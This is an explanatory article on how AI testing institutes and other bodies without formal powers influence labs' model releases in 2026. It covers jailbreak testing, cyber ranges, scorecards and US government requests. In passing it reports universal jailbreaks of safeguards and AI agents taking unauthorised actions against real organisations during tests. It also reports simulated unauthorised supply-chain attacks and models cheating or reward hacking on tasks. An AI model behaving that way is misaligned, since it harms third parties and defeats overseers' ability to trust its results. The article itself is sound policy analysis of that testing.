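# Informal Pressure by AI Regulators and Evaluators on Labs and Governments

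## Formal and informal power, and the bodies that hold it in AI

Informal pressure is an attempt by a public or expert body to change someone's conduct without a binding rule, order or penalty. Bank supervisors, drug regulators and nuclear inspectors all use it alongside the formal powers that legislatures have given them. AI is unusual because most of the bodies that test advanced models, write technical standards for them or advise governments about them have no formal powers and can only ask, warn, publish and advise. The companies that develop the most capable models (known as labs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonetheless give some of these bodies unreleased models to test, and sometimes change a model or its release date after hearing from them.

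A formal power legally binds those subject to it, through a licence that a firm must hold, an order, a fine or a rule with legal force. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (AP, November 2026) contrasts AI with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards that carmakers must follow by law. The United States briefly had a faintly similar power over AI. President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers share test results with the government, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

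Informal tools include requests, private warnings, advice, published findings, voluntary codes (sets of commitments that firms have no legal duty to sign) and guidance (an agency's non-binding statement of what it expects or how it reads the law). Published findings can be effective on their own. Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sex, age and racial background. Brookings offers this as a model for AI testing. NIST cannot order developers to improve software that performs poorly, but customers can read the ranking before they buy.

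Formal and informal power also differ in procedure. An agency that issues an order usually has to cite a statute and give reasons, and the firm can usually challenge the order in court. An official can phone the firm without citing a statute or giving reasons. The call is quick, either side can drop the matter without embarrassment, and a judge will probably never hear of it.

### A request for a two-week delay

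Suppose a lab has given an unreleased model to an evaluator for pre-deployment testing. An evaluator is a public or private body that tests AI models and reports what it finds. A few days before the launch, the evaluator's staff discover that the model can break into computer networks that earlier models failed to break into. They phone the lab and ask it to delay the launch by two weeks while they finish their tests.

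The same words in a call could amount to advice, pressure or something close to an order, depending on what the caller or its allies could order, what follows a refusal, and who would learn of the call.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own, cannot back a request to a lab with an order. It has only its reputation and whatever rights its contract with the lab contains. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with the labs. It has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments, as CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, noted in an otherwise admiring article, but its ministers do have some powers. In a House of Commons debate in May 2026, which Westminster Brief transcribed, the government pointed to existing rules on AI at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots and illegal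 content. None of these allows ministers to hold back a model because it is good at hacking.

A call from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is harder to interpret. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but "CAISI" is used for both names below. CAISI cannot order a delay either, but its parent department controls exports and used that power in 2026 against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A lab that gets a call from CAISI has to guess whether the caller speaks for the department. It might guess wrong, because CAISI had only a peripheral part in the export decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

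The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of a body that can issue orders, the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models with fines since August 2026, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office could still make an informal request by phone, but the lab would know that a formal procedure exists and that the caller's colleagues would run it.

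The consequences of refusing a request matter as much as what the law permits. Leverage is anything that can make refusing harmful, such as a contract, an export licence, future regulation or bad publicity. It can work without anyone mentioning it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab loses the same amount for every week its product is off the market. Agreeing to a request would delay release by two weeks, and a formal block would last twelve. The expected delay from refusing is twelve weeks multiplied by the chance that refusing leads to a block, so the lab should agree if it puts that chance above one in six. This is true even if whoever made the request never threatened a block and doesn't want one.

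The sum leaves out bad publicity and the possibility that the evaluator is right. A lab that sees the test results may want the two weeks for its own reasons. Outsiders can't distinguish this from giving in to pressure, so the influence of evaluators is hard to measure.

Jawboning usually means informal pressure by government officials on private firms, often with an implied threat. METR cannot jawbone anyone, since it is not part of a government. A CAISI official who asked a lab for two weeks and added that the export control office was taking an interest would clearly be jawboning. Most real requests are probably less clear, because the official leaves the firm to infer the consequence.

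Whether anyone else learns of the call depends on disclosure, which means making a request, an agreement or a finding known beyond the people who took part in it. The lab might mention the delay in its system card, the document that reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. The evaluator might publish its results, which would let outsiders judge whether the request was reasonable. If neither does, the public sees only the launch date, and neither side has to defend what it did.

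Britain and the United States differ a lot in how much they disclose about model testing. AISI keeps a public list of its work, which includes evaluations of named models from OpenAI and Anthropic and a report on one of its own tests that went wrong. In the United States, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. For now, a request from CAISI for two weeks could easily leave no public record.

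A body's mandate, meaning the purpose and limits that a legislature or government has set for it, bears on whether its staff have the right to ask a lab to hold back a release. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces a July 2025 answer in which a British minister described UK AISI's purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and researching ways to reduce them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a longer remit for CAISI. It covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, help with voluntary standards, assessments of foreign systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Neither description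 mentions or rules out asking a lab to hold back a release. It would be strange if a tester who found something alarming could only record it, but such a request is at the edge of what either government has said its institute is for.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. For UK AISI, that forum is mainly Parliament, through ministers and select committees, and the duty can be loose in practice. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) told the institute's director in a September letter that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

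### What each body can compel

Governments created the public testing institutes quickly and mostly without legislation. UK AISI grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026, and in July the new government said the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and sits inside NIST. It still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) took up in June would give it a statutory basis. NIST has had a statutory basis for more than a century, but as a measurement agency, not a regulator.

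Standards bodies publish standards that firms do not have to follow unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of Europe's national standards organisations, and a joint committee of the two is drafting the technical standards that go with the EU's AI Act. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does similar work worldwide and has published, with the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

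Private evaluators have emerged alongside the government institutes, partly because different risks require different expertise. CEPA highlights METR for its tests of whether models can replicate themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, a London start-up, for its work on models that deceive their users or scheme against them.

| Body | Legal basis | Budget or staff | What it may legally compel, December 2026 |
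|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision; no statute of its own | £60 million for research and development, 2026–27; over 100 technical staff | Nothing |
| CAISI | Commerce Department decision; no statute of its own | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026; about $15 million with loan money | Nothing |
| NIST | Act of Congress | About $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, at least $55 million of it for AI | Nothing from AI developers |
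| EU AI Office | Commission decision; enforces part of the AI Act | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Through the Commission: documents, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures, withdrawal from the EU market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| CEN and CENELEC | Private associations with a recognised role in EU law | Members' fees and EU grants | Nothing |
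| ISO | Private association under Swiss law | Members' fees and sales of standards | Nothing |
| METR | US non-profit | Donations | Nothing beyond its contracts |
| Apollo Research | Private organisation | Private funding | Nothing beyond its contracts |

The last column is nearly empty. The AI Office has the one full cell, but its powers cover only general-purpose models on the EU market. A lab that disliked the conditions could release a model elsewhere first, though at some disadvantage to itself.

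### How far apart the CAISI and UK AISI budgets are

Published comparisons of the two institutes' funding differ. AP put UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer wrote that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

Most of the gap arises because AP and Transformer count American funding differently. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes an explanatory statement in which Congress directed "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI for fiscal 2026. AP uses that figure. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

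DSIT allocated UK AISI £60 million for research and development in 2026–27, £9 million less than the year before, according to the memorandum accompanying its request to Parliament for money (DSIT, 2026). At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, which is eight times the $10 million from Congress and a little over five times the $15 million total with the loan. The previous year's £69 million would be about six times that total. AP's ratio therefore fits a comparison between Congress's money and this year's British figure, while Transformer's fits one between the total with the loan and a British figure somewhere between the two years' amounts.

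The British figure covers only research and development, so the institute's full budget may be larger, and DSIT describes the table it comes from as context, not a firm commitment. The American figure is a maximum, and the two financial years start six months apart. "Between five and eight times" is about as precise as the official figures allow, and the low end is the better guide to what CAISI can spend this year.

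### Why bodies without powers can still matter

A minister or regulator who has strong legal powers but cannot examine a model has to rely on the lab's account of what the model can do. Testing institutes can examine models themselves. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply it with versions whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. All five major US labs take part. UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the main developers, according to DSIT's (2026) annual report to Parliament.

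This access depends on goodwill. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI gets early access because developers respect it, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. An evaluator that asked for a delay before every launch, or published findings the lab thought unfair, might get the next model later. Evaluators probably limit their requests for this reason, though outsiders cannot easily check.

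Expertise is scarce enough to be a source of influence. UK AISI had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom it hired from the labs. Government testers also know things that the labs do not, because they can draw on intelligence about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. CAISI combined this kind of knowledge with a company's technical skill when it developed a chemistry test with Scale AI. Scale's head of policy explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale contributed its skill in building tests, while the government chose the subject and brought its knowledge of the risks. The 600 questions stay private so that developers cannot train models to pass them. When Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test, the models mostly kept answering even when they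 had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. This could be hard for a lab to discover alone and nearly impossible for a legislature.

CAISI and UK AISI also have access to people who do hold formal powers. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that by May 2026 drew on more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It included defence, energy and homeland security officials from the start. UK AISI's link is more personal, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

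On paper, CAISI should have more influence than UK AISI, because its own government has jurisdiction over most of the leading labs and its parent department can block exports. Transformer found the reverse. It reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but that the decision resulted from presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing for influence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is limited evidence, since CAISI may have reported problems privately. Still, the White House had removed CAISI's new director in April, four days into the job, and an institute in that position is poorly placed to press anyone. In October the administration was planning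 to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give decision-makers easier access to CAISI's findings or more influence over them.

This kind of influence also extends only to the risks being tested. In the Commons debate of May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The institute concentrates on threats such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A lab can cooperate fully on those and still release a product that causes other kinds of harm, and UK AISI has no power to stop it.

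## How test results change what labs release

Most pre-deployment tests begin with a voluntary agreement, and the public typically sees only a few paragraphs about them in the lab's system card. The lab decides which version of the model to supply, how much time to allow, how to respond to the findings and how to describe them. The evaluator chooses what to test and can publish its own account. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released on 9 July 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI described UK AISI's part in some detail.

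### Getting access

OpenAI gives both government institutes access under voluntary agreements and was among the first companies to sign them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on 5 May 2026. On the same day, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support, and they apparently don't require a lab to act on a worrying result.

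A lab can prevent pre-release testing by not handing over the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to a Financial Times story cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The refusal caused concern in Whitehall and inside UK AISI, which had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though only selected American organisations could use it.

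It is unclear why Mythos 5.1 was different. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had disclosed that AI agents in its own cyber tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them in runs with Mythos 5. UK AISI had left internet access on and switched the safeguards off, and Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations. The White House also asked for models to be withheld from UK AISI, which the next section covers. Any or none of these events may explain the refusal. A government evaluator lost its place from one version of a model to the next without any change in the law.

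### What the testers receive

The version that a lab supplies limits what a test can show. Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026) covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two products built on one model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 is for the public and blocks most help with hacking. Anthropic gave UK AISI early checkpoints of Mythos 5 (copies saved during development) to measure how well the model could hack. It also gave the institute the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to try to break.

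Testers need access to both an early checkpoint and the finished product. If they see only the finished product, they learn whether its safeguards hold but not how much damage the model could do without them. They may underrate the model that customers eventually get if they test only an early checkpoint.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI information that no real attacker would have. The testers could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. They also saw live how the system classified each request. This access makes weaknesses quicker to find, so a jailbreak that takes UK AISI hours to find might take an outsider much longer.

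Unequal access to models can unintentionally distort comparisons between them. UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would sabotage AI safety research. AISI could read Sol's full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but not that of the older models used for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore warns readers to treat the comparisons cautiously.

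### From a private finding to a fix

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one, so it is much more useful to an attacker.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. Between rounds, it privately reported the jailbreaks it found to OpenAI, which changed the safeguards. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours, and the model appeared to keep its hacking skill when jailbroken. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks. It released the model even though UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

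UK AISI's reports changed the safeguards, but there is no public sign that they changed the decision to release. A rule that a model must get through one round of testing without a universal jailbreak would have held GPT-5.6 back, but nobody had the power to impose such a rule. OpenAI argues that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so the realistic aim is to make them slow and expensive to find. That is reasonable, but it leaves OpenAI to decide how slow and expensive is enough.

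Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, with access from 3 June. OpenAI reported that it had mitigated all of their findings before launch, but did not say the same about UK AISI's findings.

Less is on record about Fable 5. Within a few hours of getting access, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days of work, the jailbreak also worked on multi-step tasks, but only some of the time, and the testers could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic wrote that it planned to improve the system over time and would keep working with the institute, but it did not name any change it had made in response to the findings.

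UK AISI judged Mythos 5's hacking ability rather than listing faults to fix. It tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Mythos 5 completed a corporate network range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but failed to complete one simulating an industrial control system. It reached step 21 of 23 on a third range, which had some basic defences and which no model had solved. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside them. This conclusion was consistent with Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos 5 and add safeguards to Fable 5, but Anthropic attributed the extra safeguards to its own evaluations and had already restricted an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for similar reasons.

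CAISI's best-documented finding dates from July 2025, when it worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, combined with another weakness, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and learned otherwise only through further work, which is an argument for giving testers more than a few days. CAISI had received early access, but it found the vulnerabilities in the released product.

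OpenAI presented this as an example of how the partnerships had improved security. It is stronger evidence of influence than most of the jailbreak cases, because OpenAI could hardly have been planning to fix flaws it did not know about.

Very little is public about what labs changed after CAISI's 40-plus evaluations. NIST gives no list of fixes, and CAISI's public reports stopped in June, which made it harder to find out, though a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared on UK AISI's website in July. CAISI's evaluations may have led labs to make dozens of private fixes, or very few.

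Outside scrutiny can also affect how a lab runs its models internally: OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside review in 2026.

### How findings reach the public

The lab writes the system card, so it decides how much space a finding gets and what context surrounds it. Anthropic printed UK AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words. OpenAI mostly summarised them, and a summary leaves more room for the lab's interpretation. For example, METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but did not consider the result robust because it caught the model cheating unusually often. OpenAI reported this and linked to METR's full report, but also suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence.

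Even when a lab prints an evaluator's statement verbatim, readers may miss it if it appears late in the report. Anthropic's executive summary concludes that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". UK AISI's account of a jailbreak within hours appears more than 60 pages later. The two can be reconciled, because Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks that work on long tasks, and UK AISI had not reliably achieved that. Anthropic also had evidence from a public bug bounty run with the security start-up Gray Swan. Participants made about 100,000 attempts on an older model with similar safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI also warned that the time its testers had taken did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models. Still, someone who read only the summary would not learn that a government team had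 partly bypassed the safeguards within hours.

An evaluator that wants more than this can publish separately, though it often lets the lab check a draft first. UK AISI publishes a lot. In spring 2026, it reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

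UK AISI's reports can also complicate a lab's claims. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI and UK AISI used different tests, so both may be right about what they measured.

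### The December 2026 tests and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities under an internal policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top cybersecurity grade, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It released the model in September, rated Critical, with stronger protections against misuse and stricter controls on OpenAI's own use of it.

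The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a private evaluator, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Since hardened targets are central to the definition, a reader could fairly have wondered whether OpenAI had rated the model too high.

UK AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes the range as a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The testers gave each model a goal but no hints.

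| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

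Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believed the models could probably do more than it had seen.

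The results fit the second criterion for a Critical rating well, because the models developed new attack methods and carried them out when given only a goal. They are weaker evidence for the first criterion, which concerns many real-world systems. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also fit the lower rating, High, that OpenAI had given it. Overall, OpenAI's ratings look right. Irregular may have reached a more cautious view because it used different targets or shorter runs. UK AISI has found that giving a model more computing power in a test raises its measured capability.

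The December tests, though, provide little evidence of influence over a lab. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months earlier on its own evidence. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model around the middle of the month. OpenAI may have adjusted something in those few days, but neither side has described any change. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the released version had stricter safeguards and that wider access required extra security vetting.

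The visible effects of the findings were outside the lab. The prime minister received the findings before a speech on AI, and the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The NCSC expected openly downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027. A lab's safeguards offer no protection once anyone can run the model on their own machines.

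### Public scorecards

Scorecards don't require a lab to grant special access. Anyone who can use a released model can test it, even if the lab declines to sign an agreement. But the results usually arrive after the release, and any pressure comes from customers, journalists and rival labs.

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it covers 17 benchmarks, including reward hacking, manipulative design and ideological bias. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, doing this in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero, because agents encounter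 such opportunities many times a day.

Models rank differently depending on the risk being tested. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something the model reads. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing such figures will start a "race to the top". The tracker is only days old, so no lab has had time to train a model in response.

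Results also depend on which measure is used. In October, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a rival measure of cheating called CheatBench (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. On Gray Swan's tracker, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and ranked behind four OpenAI models. Grok and Gemini models cheat a lot on both measures, but labs nearer the top can easily answer a disappointing score on one with a better score on another.

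The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades companies instead of models. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. No company got more than a C+ overall in the 2025 editions. The index can encourage disclosure, because companies can give the panel more information by answering a questionnaire. But a company may raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had, or by adopting one for unrelated reasons such as a new law. It is hard to identify a specific model or release that changed because of the index.

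The clearest sign that a scorecard influenced a lab's behaviour comes from an earlier Gray Swan project. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a competition that UK AISI hosted and several labs supported. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every agent failed at least once, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark. A year later, Anthropic's executive summary for Mythos 5 advertised the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

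So labs pay attention to these scores and like to publish good ones, but that doesn't show that the benchmark caused the improvement. OpenAI's models also improved on the company's own test of known prompt injections against connected apps, where GPT-5.1 resisted about 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100%. Businesses won't let an agent read their email if strangers can hijack it, so labs had good commercial reasons to work on the problem whatever their benchmark scores were.

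### Would the labs have made the changes anyway?

OpenAI tests its own safeguards on a scale that UK AISI would struggle to match. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further changes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. On this evidence, safeguards would have improved a good deal without any outside testers.

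But UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite all that computing, evidently including some that OpenAI's own search had missed or that OpenAI had not yet fixed. OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods, so a weakness reported in one model can become a routine test for the next. Testing methods also spread between labs. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks, and by June a contractor, Trajectory Labs, had spent about five days trying to use it against Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Such reuse is probably a more lasting influence than any single fix, and it doesn't depend on access to the next model.

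*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from Britain's DSIT, reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. DSIT also acknowledged that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The increase shows that safeguards improved, but the labs' own work could account for most of it. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before models are widely used. That was true of the particular jailbreaks UK AISI had reported in GPT-5.6, but not of Fable 5, which was released while the testers were still working on it.

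The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in 2024 that such voluntary testing provides no assurance, because the labs set the terms and the evaluator can't block the release of a dangerous model. The usual reply is that trust has given UK AISI and CAISI access that no British or American law guarantees. That access is impressive, and includes the monitoring system's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. A regulator with a legal right to "the model" might never have thought to ask for these, and a lab under compulsion would have less reason to offer them.

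That reply is convincing about finding faults but much less so about assuring the public. For a test to provide assurance, some possible result must be enough to stop a release, and the public descriptions of these agreements don't mention one. Every release also has to be tested. Mythos 5.1 reached its first users without a UK AISI test, and the institute, which relied on goodwill, had no way to require one.

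## Requests backed by the threat of formal action

American officials had more leverage over the labs than UK AISI did. During 2026 they repeatedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit who could use or test a model, usually without clear legal power to require it, and the labs mostly agreed. When Anthropic resisted in June, it had to take its two newest models offline the same day.

### When it pays to comply

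A firm that cares only about money should agree to a request if

C < p × S + B

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that refusing brings formal action, and S is what that action would cost the firm. B is the goodwill or business the firm would lose by refusing even if no formal action followed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials ask a lab to delay a model and the delay would cost it $50 million. The lab thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing would lead to a restriction costing $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so the lab should agree even if B is zero. The same is true for any chance above 5%.

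A government can raise p for a whole industry by acting once against one firm. If the lab had put the chance of a restriction at 2%, the expected cost of refusing would have been only $20 million, and it might well have refused. If the government then restricted a rival's model, the lab could raise its estimate to 10% and agree to the same request, even though nobody had threatened it.

Doubts about whether a restriction is legal reduce S less than one might expect, because even if a court eventually strikes the restriction down, the lawsuit can take months, and a lab can lose customers in days.

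Strictly, p should be the extra risk from refusing. If the lab thinks it faces a 6% chance of a restriction even after complying, refusing adds only four percentage points, or $40 million in expected losses. The delay is then worth accepting only if B is more than $10 million. Officials who punish firms that have cooperated therefore weaken their own future requests.

The formula leaves out the chance that the request is right, a lab's worry that agreeing once will invite more requests, and any harm to others, such as customers or a foreign evaluator.

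A good deal of evidence shows that firms respond to threats. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) cites studies of firms that changed their conduct under official pressure or to head off regulation, in fields including electricity pricing, Swedish textiles and hedge funds. These studies may overstate how often threats work, because researchers can more easily notice a request that changed something than one that a firm quietly ignored. They also mostly concern the threat of new rules for an industry, whereas the American requests of 2026 relied on the more immediate possibility that officials would use an existing power against one company.

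### The American requests of 2026

| When | Who asked | Request | Legal power to insist | Leverage | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | White House | Anthropic should not widen access to Mythos | None specific | Already poor relations with the government | Cleared a list of 111 organisations with officials, then added about 50 |
| 11–12 June | White House, Treasury and Commerce officials | Anthropic should fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Disputed | Export controls | Kept the models up until the controls arrived |
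| June | White House | OpenAI should limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | None specific | The example of Anthropic | Agreed, and released the model widely 13 days later |
| September | Office of the National Cyber Director | OpenAI and Anthropic should not give UK AISI new models before US testing | None stated | The example of Anthropic, and officials' say over who gets access | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI did not comment |

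### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released the first version of Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms under a programme called Glasswing. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic wanted the firms to find and patch flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

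The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model any further. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials apparently objected because they worried the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking skills and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no set threshold for intervening, so Anthropic could have refused. But a contract dispute with the Pentagon had already led the administration to stop federal agencies using Anthropic's models, and a refusal would have made relations worse. In the formula's terms, p was probably low and B was large.

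Anthropic kept adding users, but it involved the government in choosing them. Some weeks before the June crisis it gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. It later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked it to cut off a global telecoms company and that it did so quickly. (SK Telecom, which some news reports identified as the company, denied any such link.)

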